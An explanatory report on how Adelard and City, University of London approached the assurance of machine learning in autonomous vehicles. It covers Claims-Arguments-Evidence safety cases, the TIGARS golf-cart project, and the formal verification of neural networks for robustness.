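# How Adelard and City, University of London Analysed the Assurance of Machine Learning and Autonomy

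## Safety cases, Claims-Arguments-Evidence and the problem machine learning posed

In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) argued that machine learning is a disruptive technology and that the established ways of showing a system to be safe are not enough for it on their own. Assurance, the work of giving people justified confidence that a system has a stated property such as safety, would therefore need disruptive change too.

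The article came out of a project that the London consultancy Adelard led from 2018 to 2020, with City, University of London, the universities of Nagoya and Kanagawa, and the Japanese company Witz. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) published the fuller results as eight technical papers, or topic notes, in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. The capitals in the title spell the project's usual name, TIGARS. Companies were already deploying a first generation of self-driving vehicles, and the partners studied what it would take to justify trusting one.

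### Adelard and the Centre for Software Reliability

Bloomfield (2019) writes in *Security Informed Safety* that Adelard has worked on safety, security and resilience since 1987, in sectors including nuclear power, rail, defence, aviation and medicine. It also sells ASCE, a software tool for building and maintaining safety cases. City's Centre for Software Reliability, founded in 1983, studies how to assess and contain risk in systems that depend on software, with a strong emphasis on probability and statistics. The university is now called City St George's, University of London.

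The two organisations share people. Robin Bloomfield is a founder of Adelard and a professor at City, and Peter Bishop, Adelard's chief scientist, has also been a part-time professor there. Both facts appear in City, University of London's *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, a submission to the UK's 2021 assessment of university research. The overlap matters because much of the literature on Adelard's method comes from people who developed it, teach it or sell tools for it. The uptake figures in City's submission (over 300 organisations using ASCE, at least half of them with Adelard's own notation) come from Adelard, the tool's vendor.

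The cyber security company NCC Group bought Adelard on 21 April 2022, according to NCC Group's *Acquisition of Adelard LLP*, and the firm now trades as "Adelard, part of NCC Group". It still works on the subject and helped to produce two recent reports on AI in the civil nuclear industry for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, according to Adelard's *News*.

### Where safety cases came from

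A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, trace the usual definition to a manual that Adelard published in 1998. It requires written evidence that provides "a convincing and valid argument" that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The use and setting matter because a vehicle may be safe enough at walking pace on a private road but dangerous on a motorway, so the case for the private road does not transfer. An assurance case has the same form but can concern any property, such as security or reliability.

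British safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with prescriptive rules. Stroud (2026) recounts in *Assurance Cases* that, until the mid-1970s, workplace safety law was a collection of specific rules that legislators had adopted in response to events over some 200 years, and that these rules were hard to keep up to date with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 set a goal and let companies choose how to meet it, so they needed a way to show why their activities were safe. The Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988, and after Lord Cullen's inquiry, offshore operators had to submit a safety case demonstrating that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to people as low as was reasonably practicable.

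Bloomfield and Bishop draw three objections to prescriptive rules from this period. First, a company that carries out every mandated action has met its legal duty, so if an accident follows, the fault appears to lie with the rules and whoever set them. Second, rules are based on past experience, so they are unsuitable, or even dangerous, in an industry that innovates. Third, rules preserve the best practice of the time they were written and may eventually stop companies from adopting anything better. These objections are decades older than current machine learning, and the 2019 thesis is to a fair extent the same complaint applied to a technology that changes faster.

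In 1997 a Ministry of Defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, became the first to require a software safety case explicitly. Adelard drafted its safety case requirements, and the firm's 1998 manual, ASCAD, explained how to write a safety case. The manual's account of argument resembles that of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), although Bloomfield and Bishop say the two developed somewhat independently. For Toulmin, evidence supports a claim only through a "warrant", a reason to think that this kind of evidence bears on this kind of claim. Forty successful braking trials support the claim that a car's brakes are adequate only if the trials resemble the driving the car will do.

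Researchers at the University of York were meanwhile developing a rival, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly described in his 1998 doctoral thesis. Both methods draw a case as a tree, with a general statement at the top and evidence at the bottom. The main difference is that Adelard's method, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), keeps the diagram sparse and puts context and assumptions into accompanying text, on the view that reasoning can rarely be reduced to a flow chart. GSN was the dominant choice in UK defence when Bloomfield and Bishop wrote. The choice of notation makes little difference to the problems that machine learning raised, and Adelard's own tool supports both.

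A document can meet the content requirements of ISO/IEC 15026-2, the international standard for assurance cases, and still fall well short of what an assurance case is supposed to be. Under the 2011 edition, as ISO (2011) summarised it, a case had to contain a top-level claim about a property of a system, systematic argumentation for that claim, and the evidence and explicit assumptions beneath it. According to the scope statement in BSI's *Systems and software engineering*, the standard required these contents to exist but placed no requirements on their quality. The edition that replaced it, ISO (2022), keeps that limit, and IEEE (2022) adds that it prescribes no particular notation. However, the definition of an assurance case in the wider 15026 series, which Stroud reproduces, calls for a "convincing and sound" argument, where soundness means that the premises are true and the conclusion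 follows from them.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and the five Blocks

In CAE, a claim is an assertion about a property of the system or part of it. A claim that supports a higher one is a subclaim, and a claim that the writer asserts without justification is an assumption. Evidence is factual material such as test results, design records, operating history and formal analysis. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or subclaims to the claim they support, and CAE requires engineers to spell it out.

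By Bloomfield and Bishop's account, engineers in 2010 usually broke claims down very informally and had little guidance on how to do it. Adelard began its response by studying real safety cases from a range of industries, and found only a limited number of ways of breaking a claim down. It used these findings to develop the CAE Blocks, the five kinds of argument step that the method permits.

| Block | What the step does | What has to be true for it to work |
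|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Gives a vague claim a more precise meaning | The precise version captures what the vague one was for |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into claims about parts, functions or attributes | The parts cover the whole and combine as supposed |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object | The two objects are equivalent in the relevant respect |
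| Calculation or proof | Derives a value or a result | The formula or model applies to this system |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to evidence | The evidence is trustworthy and bears on this claim |

The right-hand column gives typical side claims. A side claim is an extra claim that must hold for the argument step to be valid, and side claims do more than any other part of CAE to expose weak reasoning. Bloomfield and Bishop describe an early form of the idea, in which adding the right "side-condition" to a set of subclaims makes them sufficient to demonstrate the claim above them. They report that a proof tool called PVS had shown the approach to be sound. A working engineer could then use a checklist or, in principle, attempt a formal proof. In the first topic note, Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims to keep the outline short, but warn that a real application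 would have to state and justify them.

Suppose a hospital wants to run a driverless shuttle on its private roads. The top claim of its safety case is "the vehicle is adequately safe". No test can support or refute this claim, because nobody has yet decided what would count as a failure.

Concretion turns the claim into something like "in daylight, at 15 km/h or less, the shuttle stops before it reaches a person standing in its path ten metres or more ahead". The side claim is that this is enough to make the shuttle adequately safe on these roads. That is false as it stands, because people also step out from behind parked ambulances three metres ahead, and the roads get dark. The hospital needs further claims to cover those situations, or a reason why they cannot arise.

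Decomposition then divides the stopping claim by function:

- the camera software detects the person within half a second;
- the control software commands the brakes within another half second;
- the brakes stop the shuttle within five metres of the command.

A calculation checks that the numbers fit. At 15 km/h the shuttle covers about 4.2 metres a second, so the two delays use up 4.2 metres between them and braking uses at most five, for a total of about 9.2. That is less than ten. The side claim is that the delays and distances do simply add up, and that no other component can cancel the brake command. (Whether the timings of subcomponents are additive is Bloomfield and Bishop's own example of a side-condition.)

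Engineers can now settle the claim about the brakes with a test. They drive the shuttle at 15 km/h, full and empty, on wet and dry tarmac, and measure how far it takes to stop. The results support the claim if the longest stop is 4.3 metres, but a single stop of 5.6 metres refutes it. If the engineers tested a prototype, they also need a substitution step, with a side claim that the production shuttle brakes in the same way.

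The claim about the camera software is far harder to settle than the claim about the brakes, though the two look alike. "A person" includes a child in a hospital gown, someone in a wheelchair and someone bending to tie a shoelace. If the software has learned to recognise people from examples, no engineer wrote down the rule it uses.

### Why compliance and experience count for less when behaviour is learned

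Most software in safety-critical products has reached the market because its developer complied with a recognised standard, pointed to a long record of trouble-free use, or did both. Neither shows whether the particular system has the property that matters. A claim-based approach starts from that property. Bloomfield and Bishop's slogan for it is "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried." Compliance and experience can still serve as evidence for particular claims. Adelard usually presents the approach as a triangle whose corners are compliance, claims about the system's behaviour and a search for known kinds of vulnerability.

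Machine learning poses two difficulties for compliance with standards. In 2019, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that validated standards, policies and guidance for such novel technologies were still lacking, so a developer had little to comply with. The topic note goes further: for components that use machine learning it is "not possible to rely on standards", and relying on them for the whole vehicle is also questionable. The authors still valued standards for spreading good practice and a shared vocabulary.

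The other difficulty would remain even with a complete set of standards. Conventional software standards are based on engineers writing down what the software must do, designing it to do that, and checking each stage against the one before. A good process is then some evidence of a good product, because an assessor can trace a requirement through to the code that implements it. With a trained network, the developers choose the data, the network's structure and the training procedure, and the training produces the behaviour. According to Stroud, the network therefore lacks complete requirements for its behaviour, and its behaviour does not correspond directly to the design intent. In the shuttle example, the developers can document every stage of training and still have no written requirement that distinguishes a person from a coat stand. Careful work by the developers is therefore weaker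 evidence about the camera software than it would be about the brake controller.

The more intuitive approach is to infer risk from experience, by putting the vehicles on the road and counting accidents. Bloomfield and colleagues call this "drive to safety" and judge it unlikely to succeed by itself, especially when security threats are considered. Demonstrating a very low accident rate takes a great deal of driving. A driving record also predicts future performance only if conditions stay similar, and attackers try to create conditions that the record does not contain. The record may also come from an earlier version of the system, because developers retrain networks on new data, and a retrained network may respond differently to an image that the old one handled well. In CAE terms, applying the old record to the new network is a substitution, which needs a side claim that the two networks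 are equivalent, and nobody has shown that they are. Conventional software changes too, but engineers can at least inspect the lines they altered.

Combining the two routes is better than relying on one, but the gain is limited. Safety engineers call the separate lines of argument in a case its "legs", and Bloomfield and Bishop report modelling work on cases with two legs. If each leg leaves a 10% doubt about the claim, the two together cannot be expected to leave only 1%, because that would require the legs to fail independently.

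A claim-based approach is attractive here because it is flexible enough to admit any kind of evidence that an argument can connect to a claim, but that evidence still has to be produced. In their topic note, Bloomfield and colleagues call constructing an assurance case for an autonomous vehicle an open problem, partly because different communities disagree about what properties such as "ethical" or "fair" mean for such a system, and partly because some of the necessary testing and verification methods may not exist. They see the significant new challenges as ones of reasoning and evidence, which better diagrams would do little to solve. The 2019 article also leaves open whether the existing Blocks are sufficient for systems that use machine learning.

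At that point, engineers could use CAE to find where a case broke down. When they work down from a top claim and reach a subclaim for which no adequate specification, evidence, method or standard is available, like the one about the hospital shuttle's camera, they have found an assurance gap. The TIGARS team looked for such gaps by outlining a case for an experimental vehicle, from claims about its social setting down to claims about its learned components.

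## The golf cart and the outline of its safety case

According to the University of York's *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS (TIGARS)*, the project started with a workshop where its British and Japanese partners looked for assurance gaps in an experimental vehicle. York part-funded the project through the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, its partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation. The second funder is less clear. The project's reports thank the UK Department for Transport, but Adelard's *TIGARS* names the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government body that advised on security.

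The partners divided the eight topic notes roughly by expertise. Adelard's staff wrote the notes on assurance and formal verification, and the Kanagawa group wrote those on open systems and standards. A Nagoya researcher led the note on resilience, an engineer from Witz helped with the one on testing, and Peter Popov of City contributed to the one on diversity. The partners wrote for newcomers who understood AI but not safety engineering, and for established manufacturers that understood safety engineering but not AI.

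The 2019 article is an earlier and much shorter account of the same work. Bloomfield and colleagues cover gaps in requirements, security, and verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification, and that the specification is the right one), but leave out ethics and the use of diverse components. They conclude that engineers could apply some existing techniques, such as advanced analysis of program code, but that other gaps needed new techniques. They also ask developers to share data on algorithms, training sets, benchmarks and incidents in enough detail for outsiders to analyse.

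### The cart

The main test vehicle was a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a taxi on private property. The team also ran some experiments with neural networks on a Donkey car, a radio-controlled model car with a small computer and open-source driving software.

The cart measured distance with a stereo camera and a LiDAR unit. The camera took images from two slightly different positions, and software used an object's apparent shift between them to calculate its distance. The LiDAR used laser light. YOLO, an open-source image-recognition network, labelled objects in the camera images as people, vehicles or something else. The control software set the cart's speed according to what was ahead and how far away it was. If the cart came too close to a vehicle in front, it was supposed to slow down, let the gap grow and then speed up again. If the gap fell below a shorter safety distance, it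 was supposed to brake to a stop.

Bloomfield and colleagues write that, as long as YOLO had detected a vehicle, the cart gave more weight to the LiDAR's distance than to the camera's, which it used as a check. The design therefore depended a good deal on YOLO, the learned component, even though the more trusted distance came from the LiDAR. The LiDAR also served as a separate safeguard for the camera's blind spot.

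A developer of vehicle subsystems was building the cart from off-the-shelf parts and its own software. The cart was a research vehicle not developed to any automotive standard, so compliance could contribute very little to its safety case. The off-the-shelf parts added to the difficulty, because whoever assembles such parts may know little about how their makers designed and tested them. In the 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues describe this mixture of parts as typical of advanced vehicles at the time. They found it hard to apportion trust among the parts, that is, to decide how reliable the camera, the network and the LiDAR each had to be for the whole vehicle to be safe enough.

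Some findings about the golf cart apply more widely to self-driving vehicles than others. Its weak security may reflect only its immaturity, and the researchers expected commercial vehicles to be better protected. But the lack of a written rule for recognising a pedestrian would also affect a much more expensive vehicle, because it comes from the way people train neural networks.

### Working down from claims and up from evidence

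The team looked for gaps in a safety case by working down from the top claim and up from the evidence that available techniques could produce, asking what each piece of evidence would support. They recorded a gap wherever the two lines of reasoning did not meet.

For the cart, engineers working down might start with the claim "the cart stops before it reaches a pedestrian" and arrive at "the object-detection software reports every pedestrian within 20 metres of the cart's path". Working up, they find that a test on 10,000 photographs supports a claim about those photographs, and about others to the extent that they are similar. An analysis of the program that runs the network can show that the program is free of certain coding errors. Both results are useful, but together they do not establish that the software will report every pedestrian.

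Engineers who only work down from the top claim can end up with low-level claims that nobody knows how to support. Those who only work up from the evidence tend to collect whatever their tools produce most easily, whether or not any claim needs it. A company that already has a large testing programme is probably more prone to the second mistake than the first.

To supplement this exercise, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the literature, assessed the cart, and studied their industrial partners' development processes. They considered the cart's current state and how its developers expected to use it over roughly the next two years. They also looked for gaps in CAE itself. For example, engineers might need a new kind of argument to work out from experimental data how much different subsystems each contribute to safety.

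The method can only reveal gaps beneath claims that somebody has thought to make. If the engineers forget that the cart may meet a horse, the case will contain no claim about horses and therefore show no gap there. The result also depends on how well the team knows the available techniques, so an assurance gap is a considered judgement by a particular group at a particular time.

### The three questions

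In the first topic note, Bloomfield and colleagues organise their outline case around three questions: how much trust the system needs, whether it deserves that trust when it goes into service, and whether it will continue to deserve it. They describe it as a case for a generic autonomous vehicle, so it is closer to a template informed by the cart than a finished case for it.

#### How much trust the system needs

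The outline starts with a claim of high confidence that the "system meets key properties". To make this precise, engineers must specify whether "the system" means a vehicle or a whole transport service, and which properties are key. The Adelard and City researchers suggest drawing on published ethical principles, such as those of the European Commission's expert group on AI, and on principles from the car industry.

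The answers depend heavily on how the vehicle is used. A slow vehicle in a restricted area, for example, needs a different "minimum risk condition" from one that takes over the driving on a motorway. The authors say this condition defines when the vehicle must change to manual use. A handover may suit a motorway car with a licensed driver in the front seat, but it is of little use in a taxi whose passengers cannot drive.

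Another question is whether the organisation has the competence, commitment and resources to deliver a trustworthy system. Adelard and City do not expect strict proof of this, but would treat its absence as grounds for concern.

#### Whether the system deserves trust at deployment

To answer the second question, engineers need to connect the behaviour of the whole vehicle to the behaviour of its parts. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to divide the top claim by architecture first and then by attribute, such as safety, timing or reliability. They prefer this to starting with the attributes and looking for each one in every component, mainly because some attributes, including safety, make no sense for a component on its own. If YOLO misses a pedestrian, the vehicle may or may not hit them, depending on whether the LiDAR detects the same person and what the control software does next.

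They also point out that some claims about components do not come from dividing up the vehicle's requirements. For instance, the case may need a claim about who supplied a part or how its maker will update it.

For the cart, one line of claims might run as follows:

1. When it enters service, the cart can carry passengers around the estate with the required level of safety.
2. The object-detection component does what the rest of the cart relies on it to do. (This step divides the cart by architecture, and there are parallel claims about the LiDAR, the control software and the brakes.)
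3. The trained network does its part, and so does the platform, meaning the computer and conventional software that run it. (This step divides the component by architecture.)
4. The network identifies pedestrians accurately enough, and the platform delivers each result in time. (Only this step divides by attribute.)

Each component needs three further claims: that its developers have defined the right behaviour for it, that it behaves that way when deployed, and that it will continue to do so. The first claim fails for the network because nobody has fully defined what counts as a pedestrian in an image. Bloomfield and colleagues judged that the available verification and testing techniques were not mature enough to support the second. One response is to make the case rely less on the network by adding different components that do the same job or a simpler monitor that can override it.

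The researchers leave much of this part of the case unwritten. The omitted side claims matter most at the architectural steps, where components that work separately must also work together. The researchers exclude the supply chain from the project's scope, although a cart made largely of bought-in parts depends on it. They also exclude the full justification for initial deployment, noting that a real case would have to deal with changes to the design and the software versions. An operator deciding whether to let passengers board would want that justification, so on the second question the outline mostly lists what must be shown without showing it.

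#### Whether the system will go on deserving trust

The outline divides the third question into three claims: the agreed changes to the system are adequate, people carry them out, and someone notices when a change is needed and is accountable for dealing with it. For a learned component, changes include new training data and new versions of the training tools, and each may require engineers to validate the network again. The update process also needs protection, because an attacker who controls it can alter the vehicle remotely.

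The authors say that the lowest claims in the outline need expansion and further research, especially those about learned components. A year later, Adelard took the work further in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a 135-page document that sets out argument templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl.

### The requirements gap

The cart's developers could not fully answer even the first question, which requires no testing of the vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues trace this to what they call the innovation lifecycle. In conventional safety engineering, a customer or manufacturer says what a product is for, and engineers derive its requirements from that. The makers of autonomous vehicles often begin instead with a platform, such as a cart that can carry sensors and a computer. They use it to try out technologies, and the product takes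 shape later. Bloomfield and colleagues believed this sequence was already typical of many companies and would become more common as suppliers packaged machine-learning components as products.

The gap arises because the amount of trust a vehicle needs depends on its use. Engineers cannot assess the risks until they know where the vehicles will run, how many there will be and who will rely on them. Without that assessment, they have no basis for deciding how often the network may miss a pedestrian or how capable an attacker the design must withstand. A test may show that the network finds 99% of pedestrians, but engineers cannot judge whether that is good enough without a target.

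The authors consider the gap most serious for security and for systemic risks, which grow with the scale of deployment. They argue that a vehicle intended as a key part of a city's transport has more demanding requirements, which developers need to reflect in the early trials.

In the 2019 article and again in the topic note on security, they advise developers to define the innovation lifecycle explicitly and assess how feasible it will be to add assurance and security along the way. Developers should consider the effect of security on safety at every stage. If the requirements are largely undefined at the start, developers should ask then whether they can realistically discover them as they go, including whether the architecture can change enough to meet requirements that emerge late and whether the evidence can keep up. The project's final recommendations similarly make the assurance strategy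 a key part of the overall design.

There is a reasonable case for a more agile approach, since developers may not know what a new technology is good for until they have tried it, and a detailed plan written too early could be mostly guesswork. Bloomfield and colleagues accept progressive discovery as an alternative, but warn that it might produce solutions that do not scale or, in the extreme, that nobody could deploy. They give no example of a vehicle that failed in this way, and they base their view of what is typical on their own experience and their partners' practices. Their warning is therefore best read as an engineering argument, though a strong one, as simple arithmetic shows.

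### The same cart on an estate and in a city

Suppose a private estate runs one cart for 20 kilometres a day, 300 days a year, or 6,000 kilometres a year. If the owners will accept at most one injury in ten years, the cart must cause no more than one injury per 60,000 kilometres.

A city then buys 500 of the same carts and runs each for 100 kilometres a day, a total of 18.25 million kilometres a year. Even if the city accepts one injury a year, ten times as many as the estate accepts, its carts may cause only one per 18.25 million kilometres. Each cart must therefore be about 300 times safer per kilometre than on the estate, even before allowing for the heavier traffic.

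Minor faults also matter more in the city. If carts brake for no reason once every 1,000 kilometres, the estate has six unnecessary stops a year, which mildly annoy passengers, while the city has 50 a day, some of them in the middle of junctions.

Carts may also fail together. On the estate, a breakdown inconveniences a few people, who can walk. The city's 500 carts all run the same software, so one bad update or successful attack could stop the entire fleet. Watching a single cart on an estate would not reveal the need to prevent this. Bloomfield and colleagues give city-wide loss of mobility services as an example of systemic risk.

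Training the network a little longer is unlikely to produce a 300-fold improvement. The designers may need a second, different way of detecting people, with its own sensors, wiring and computing power, and the original cart may have no room for these. The earlier trials would then be evidence about a different design. That evidence would also be limited, because ten years on the estate amount to 60,000 kilometres, a little more than the city's carts cover in a day.

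Stating the use in advance can also reduce the work, because developers who commit to the estate can aim for the lower target and need not show that the cart is safe in city conditions.

A Japanese service provides an example of such a commitment, though its vehicles differ from the one in TIGARS. In May 2023 the authorities approved driverless operation in the town of Eiheiji for vehicles that Yamaha had based on an electric cart. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gave the conditions in its announcement, *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023). Three vehicles, with a fourth in reserve, were to follow a guide wire along about two kilometres of former railway at no more than 12 km/h. They were not to run in heavy rain, snow or dense fog, on frozen surfaces, or at night when they could not detect pedestrians.

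That October one of them hit the pedal of a parked bicycle. According to the Japan Times (2023), the town found that the camera had failed to recognise the bicycle, although the vehicle's other sensor unit had detected it. The vehicle was moving at about 4 km/h and none of the four passengers was hurt.

The accident shows that a precise statement of use can answer the first of the three questions and leave the second open. The published conditions covered the route, the weather and the speed, but did not specify which objects the camera had to recognise or how reliably. One accident is little evidence of how often such failures happen, and the low speed probably helped to keep this one minor.

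## Formal verification of neural networks and the missing specifications

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property in every case the statement covers. A proof about the golf cart's braking software would cover every combination of speed and distance, including those that engineers would not think to test. Proof therefore looks like a natural way to support the claim that the object-detection software reports every pedestrian near the cart's path, which the cart's safety case could not establish.

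A proof needs a precise statement to prove, which engineers call a specification. For the braking software they might write "whenever the measured gap is below three metres, the software commands full braking within 50 milliseconds". A trained network is defined as precisely as that software, since it is a long formula with fixed numbers, but it lacks a specification.

Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan of Adelard examined the problem in the topic note on formal verification in the TIGARS collection by Bloomfield and colleagues. Traditional formal methods rely on a link between design and behaviour that a trained network lacks. Research on verifying networks was at an early stage when they wrote, and most of it concerned pointwise robustness, because researchers had no other specification made for machine learning.

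### Pointwise robustness

Researchers took up this property because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network mislabels them. One quick way to make them, the fast gradient sign method, works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. The effects of these shifts add up. If a score depends on 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, shifting every value by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 1.

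A classifier is robust at an input if small changes to that input don't alter the label it assigns. Formally, a classifier f is robust at an input x for a radius η (the Greek letter eta) if f(y) = f(x) for every input y whose distance from x is at most η. Someone also has to choose a norm, which is a way of measuring distance. For images, the usual choice is the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single pixel value.

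Suppose a toy classifier takes two pixels with brightnesses a and b, both between 0 and 1. It computes the score 3a − 2b − 0.5 and outputs "person" if the score is positive and "road" otherwise. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.5, so the output is "person".

- For η = 0.05, the worst permitted picture is a = 0.55, b = 0.45. Its score is 0.25, so the answer is still "person" and the classifier is robust at this point.
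- For η = 0.12, the worst permitted picture is a = 0.48, b = 0.52. Its score is −0.10, so the answer changes to "road", and this one counterexample refutes the property.

The limit is η = 0.1. Whether the classifier passes depends on the norm as well as the radius. With straight-line distance, the limit at the same point would be about 0.139, so the classifier would pass at η = 0.12 instead of failing.

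The definition does not require the label to be correct. If the toy picture showed an empty road, the classifier would be wrong but still robust, and a classifier that labelled every input "road" would be robust everywhere.

Checking the toy example is easy because its formula is a straight line. Most networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit is either on or off, and the formula is linear only while none of them switches. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that checking them one by one is practical only for very small networks.

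### Three early verification methods

Khlaaf and Ryan reviewed three methods for proving robustness. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published the first in 2010. They replaced the smooth curves inside a network with simpler approximations, gave the result to a general-purpose logic solver, and refined the approximation whenever the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network. The method worked only for networks with one hidden layer, and the network in the case study had fewer than a dozen hidden neurons.

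In 2016, Huang and colleagues extended verification to networks with six layers and hundreds of neurons. They replaced the infinitely many inputs around a point with a finite set, checked that all of these received the same label, and carried the check through the network layer by layer. To keep this manageable, they assumed that only some of the hidden neurons matter for any given input. Khlaaf and Ryan point out that an attacker could manipulate one of the neurons the analysis ignored. Katz and colleagues add that the result holds only if the finite set represents all the inputs around the point.

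Reluplex, the third method, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving large sets of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that would violate the property, without sampling, and temporarily lets individual ReLUs hold inconsistent values. It then repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when a unit has needed repair five times. In practice, it often had to split on only about a tenth of the units. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours each. The best of the five solved three properties, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

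Reluplex handled only ReLU networks, and Khlaaf and Ryan judged it less scalable than Huang and colleagues' method. It also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its inventors could not fully guarantee that its answers were sound.

### Four objections to the property

Khlaaf and Ryan's main criticism concerns pointwise robustness itself, so a better method for proving it would not answer them.

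They first note that nobody has a principled way of choosing the radius η for a photograph, and they call the values that researchers used arbitrary and conservative. For example, in the Reluplex experiments, Katz and colleagues tested one network at five arbitrary points. At one point the network was robust for a radius of 0.025 but not 0.05, while at another it was still robust at 0.1. They concluded that people would need to set acceptable thresholds point by point, which is hard to imagine for a camera that takes many pictures a second.

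A proof also covers only inputs close to one that somebody already has. Like a test on photographs, it leaves out scenes unlike any already collected, and nobody can list those scenes in advance.

The third objection is that the usual norms are a poor guide to what people see. Khlaaf and Ryan reproduce a set of images that are all equally far from an original by such a measure, although some look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged. This mismatch could be dangerous on the road. At dusk, a pedestrian in a dark coat might differ from the tarmac behind by only ten brightness levels out of 255, so painting the pedestrian out would change no pixel by more than ten levels. With η set at ten levels, the specification would therefore require the same label with and without the pedestrian. It would not cover brightening the whole picture by 20 levels, which would change nothing that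 matters to a driver.

Finally, an attacker rarely needs a subtle change. In 2018, a group including Ian Goodfellow, who co-invented the fast gradient sign method, reported finding no compelling example of an attack that had to be invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. This is a strong objection to robustness as a security measure, but it matters less for accidental disturbances such as sensor noise.

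Khlaaf and Ryan wrote that they "fail to see the claim" about an autonomous system's safety that pointwise robustness could support. They also suspected that fragility is intrinsic to such classifiers and therefore not something developers could simply patch.

### Robustness as partial evidence

Verification researchers make a more modest case for robustness. Katz and colleagues treat it as a safety consideration because a slight disturbance can lead a network to a wrong answer, and they note that developers can use the counterexamples as further training data. Collins Aerospace argues that checking a trained model's correctness and robustness is a crucial step in showing that the model has no unintended functions, and that aviation authorities will need such methods before they approve products based on machine learning. The company made this argument when it supplied test problems to an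 annual competition for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the competition's 2025 results.

The Collins networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Some of the properties limit how much the estimate may change when between two and 16 readings are off by 5% to 40%. The objection about η is much weaker here, because engineers can take the radius from the known error of the sensor. A safety case can usefully include the subclaim that, at these operating points, sensor errors of up to 5% do not push the estimate outside its permitted range, and a robustness proof supports that subclaim directly. In 2025, six tools each settled all 62 Collins properties, proving 39 and refuting 23.

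Refutations are also useful because they can reveal weaknesses that test accuracy does not. The same competition included three compact networks for recognising German traffic signs, two of which were more than 95% accurate in ordinary tests. Researchers specified robustness around nine photographs at five radii each, giving 45 properties. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples to 43 of them and proved none.

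Khlaaf and Ryan's conclusion is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is much closer to the truth for the golf cart. A robustness proof could support the claim that camera noise does not change YOLO's labels on 1,000 recorded scenes. To conclude from this that the software reports every pedestrian, engineers would need side claims that the labels were right, that real noise stays within η, and that the 1,000 scenes represent everything the cart will meet. The last side claim matters most, and an ordinary test on photographs depends on it just as much as the proof does.

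Provable robustness also has a drawback. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for image classifiers that a researcher had trained with state-of-the-art methods to be provably robust. In the table, "certified accuracy" is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably continues to label correctly throughout the radius.

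| Image set and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 consists of very small pictures of ten kinds of object. Raising the radius from two brightness levels to eight reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points, and a pedestrian detector with 57% accuracy would be no use on a road.

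### ACAS Xu and the pedestrian

Reluplex could also prove properties that clearly matter for safety. Katz and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers first built it as a table that gave the right advice for each combination of sensor readings. The table took up over two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes.

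Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Engineers can write useful specifications for these networks as inequalities. One of the ten properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within a given range of positions and speeds. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks the team tried it on.

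One network broke a rule about which advice it could give when the aircraft were far apart vertically. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never rank as the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed for 35 of the 36 networks on which Reluplex reached an answer. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The specification was wrong, so the networks were left unchanged. Even with a table to work from, people had to judge whether the written property was the one they wanted.

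Khlaaf and Ryan thought formal verification was promising for well-specified systems that developers want to rebuild with machine learning, and that some planning software in autonomous vehicles might qualify. For example, engineers could specify a network that set the golf cart's speed from a list of labelled objects and their distances. But they argued that such methods apply only where developers could have built the system by conventional means.

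Perception is different because developers use networks for it when they cannot write down the rule. In the 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues call perception algorithms "notoriously difficult to specify, let alone, verify". ACAS Xu receives "distance to the intruder" as a number, whereas a camera delivers thousands of brightness values, and no known inequality over those values separates pictures with a pedestrian from pictures without one. A set of labelled photographs cannot replace such a rule, because it gives the right answer only for the photographs in the set.

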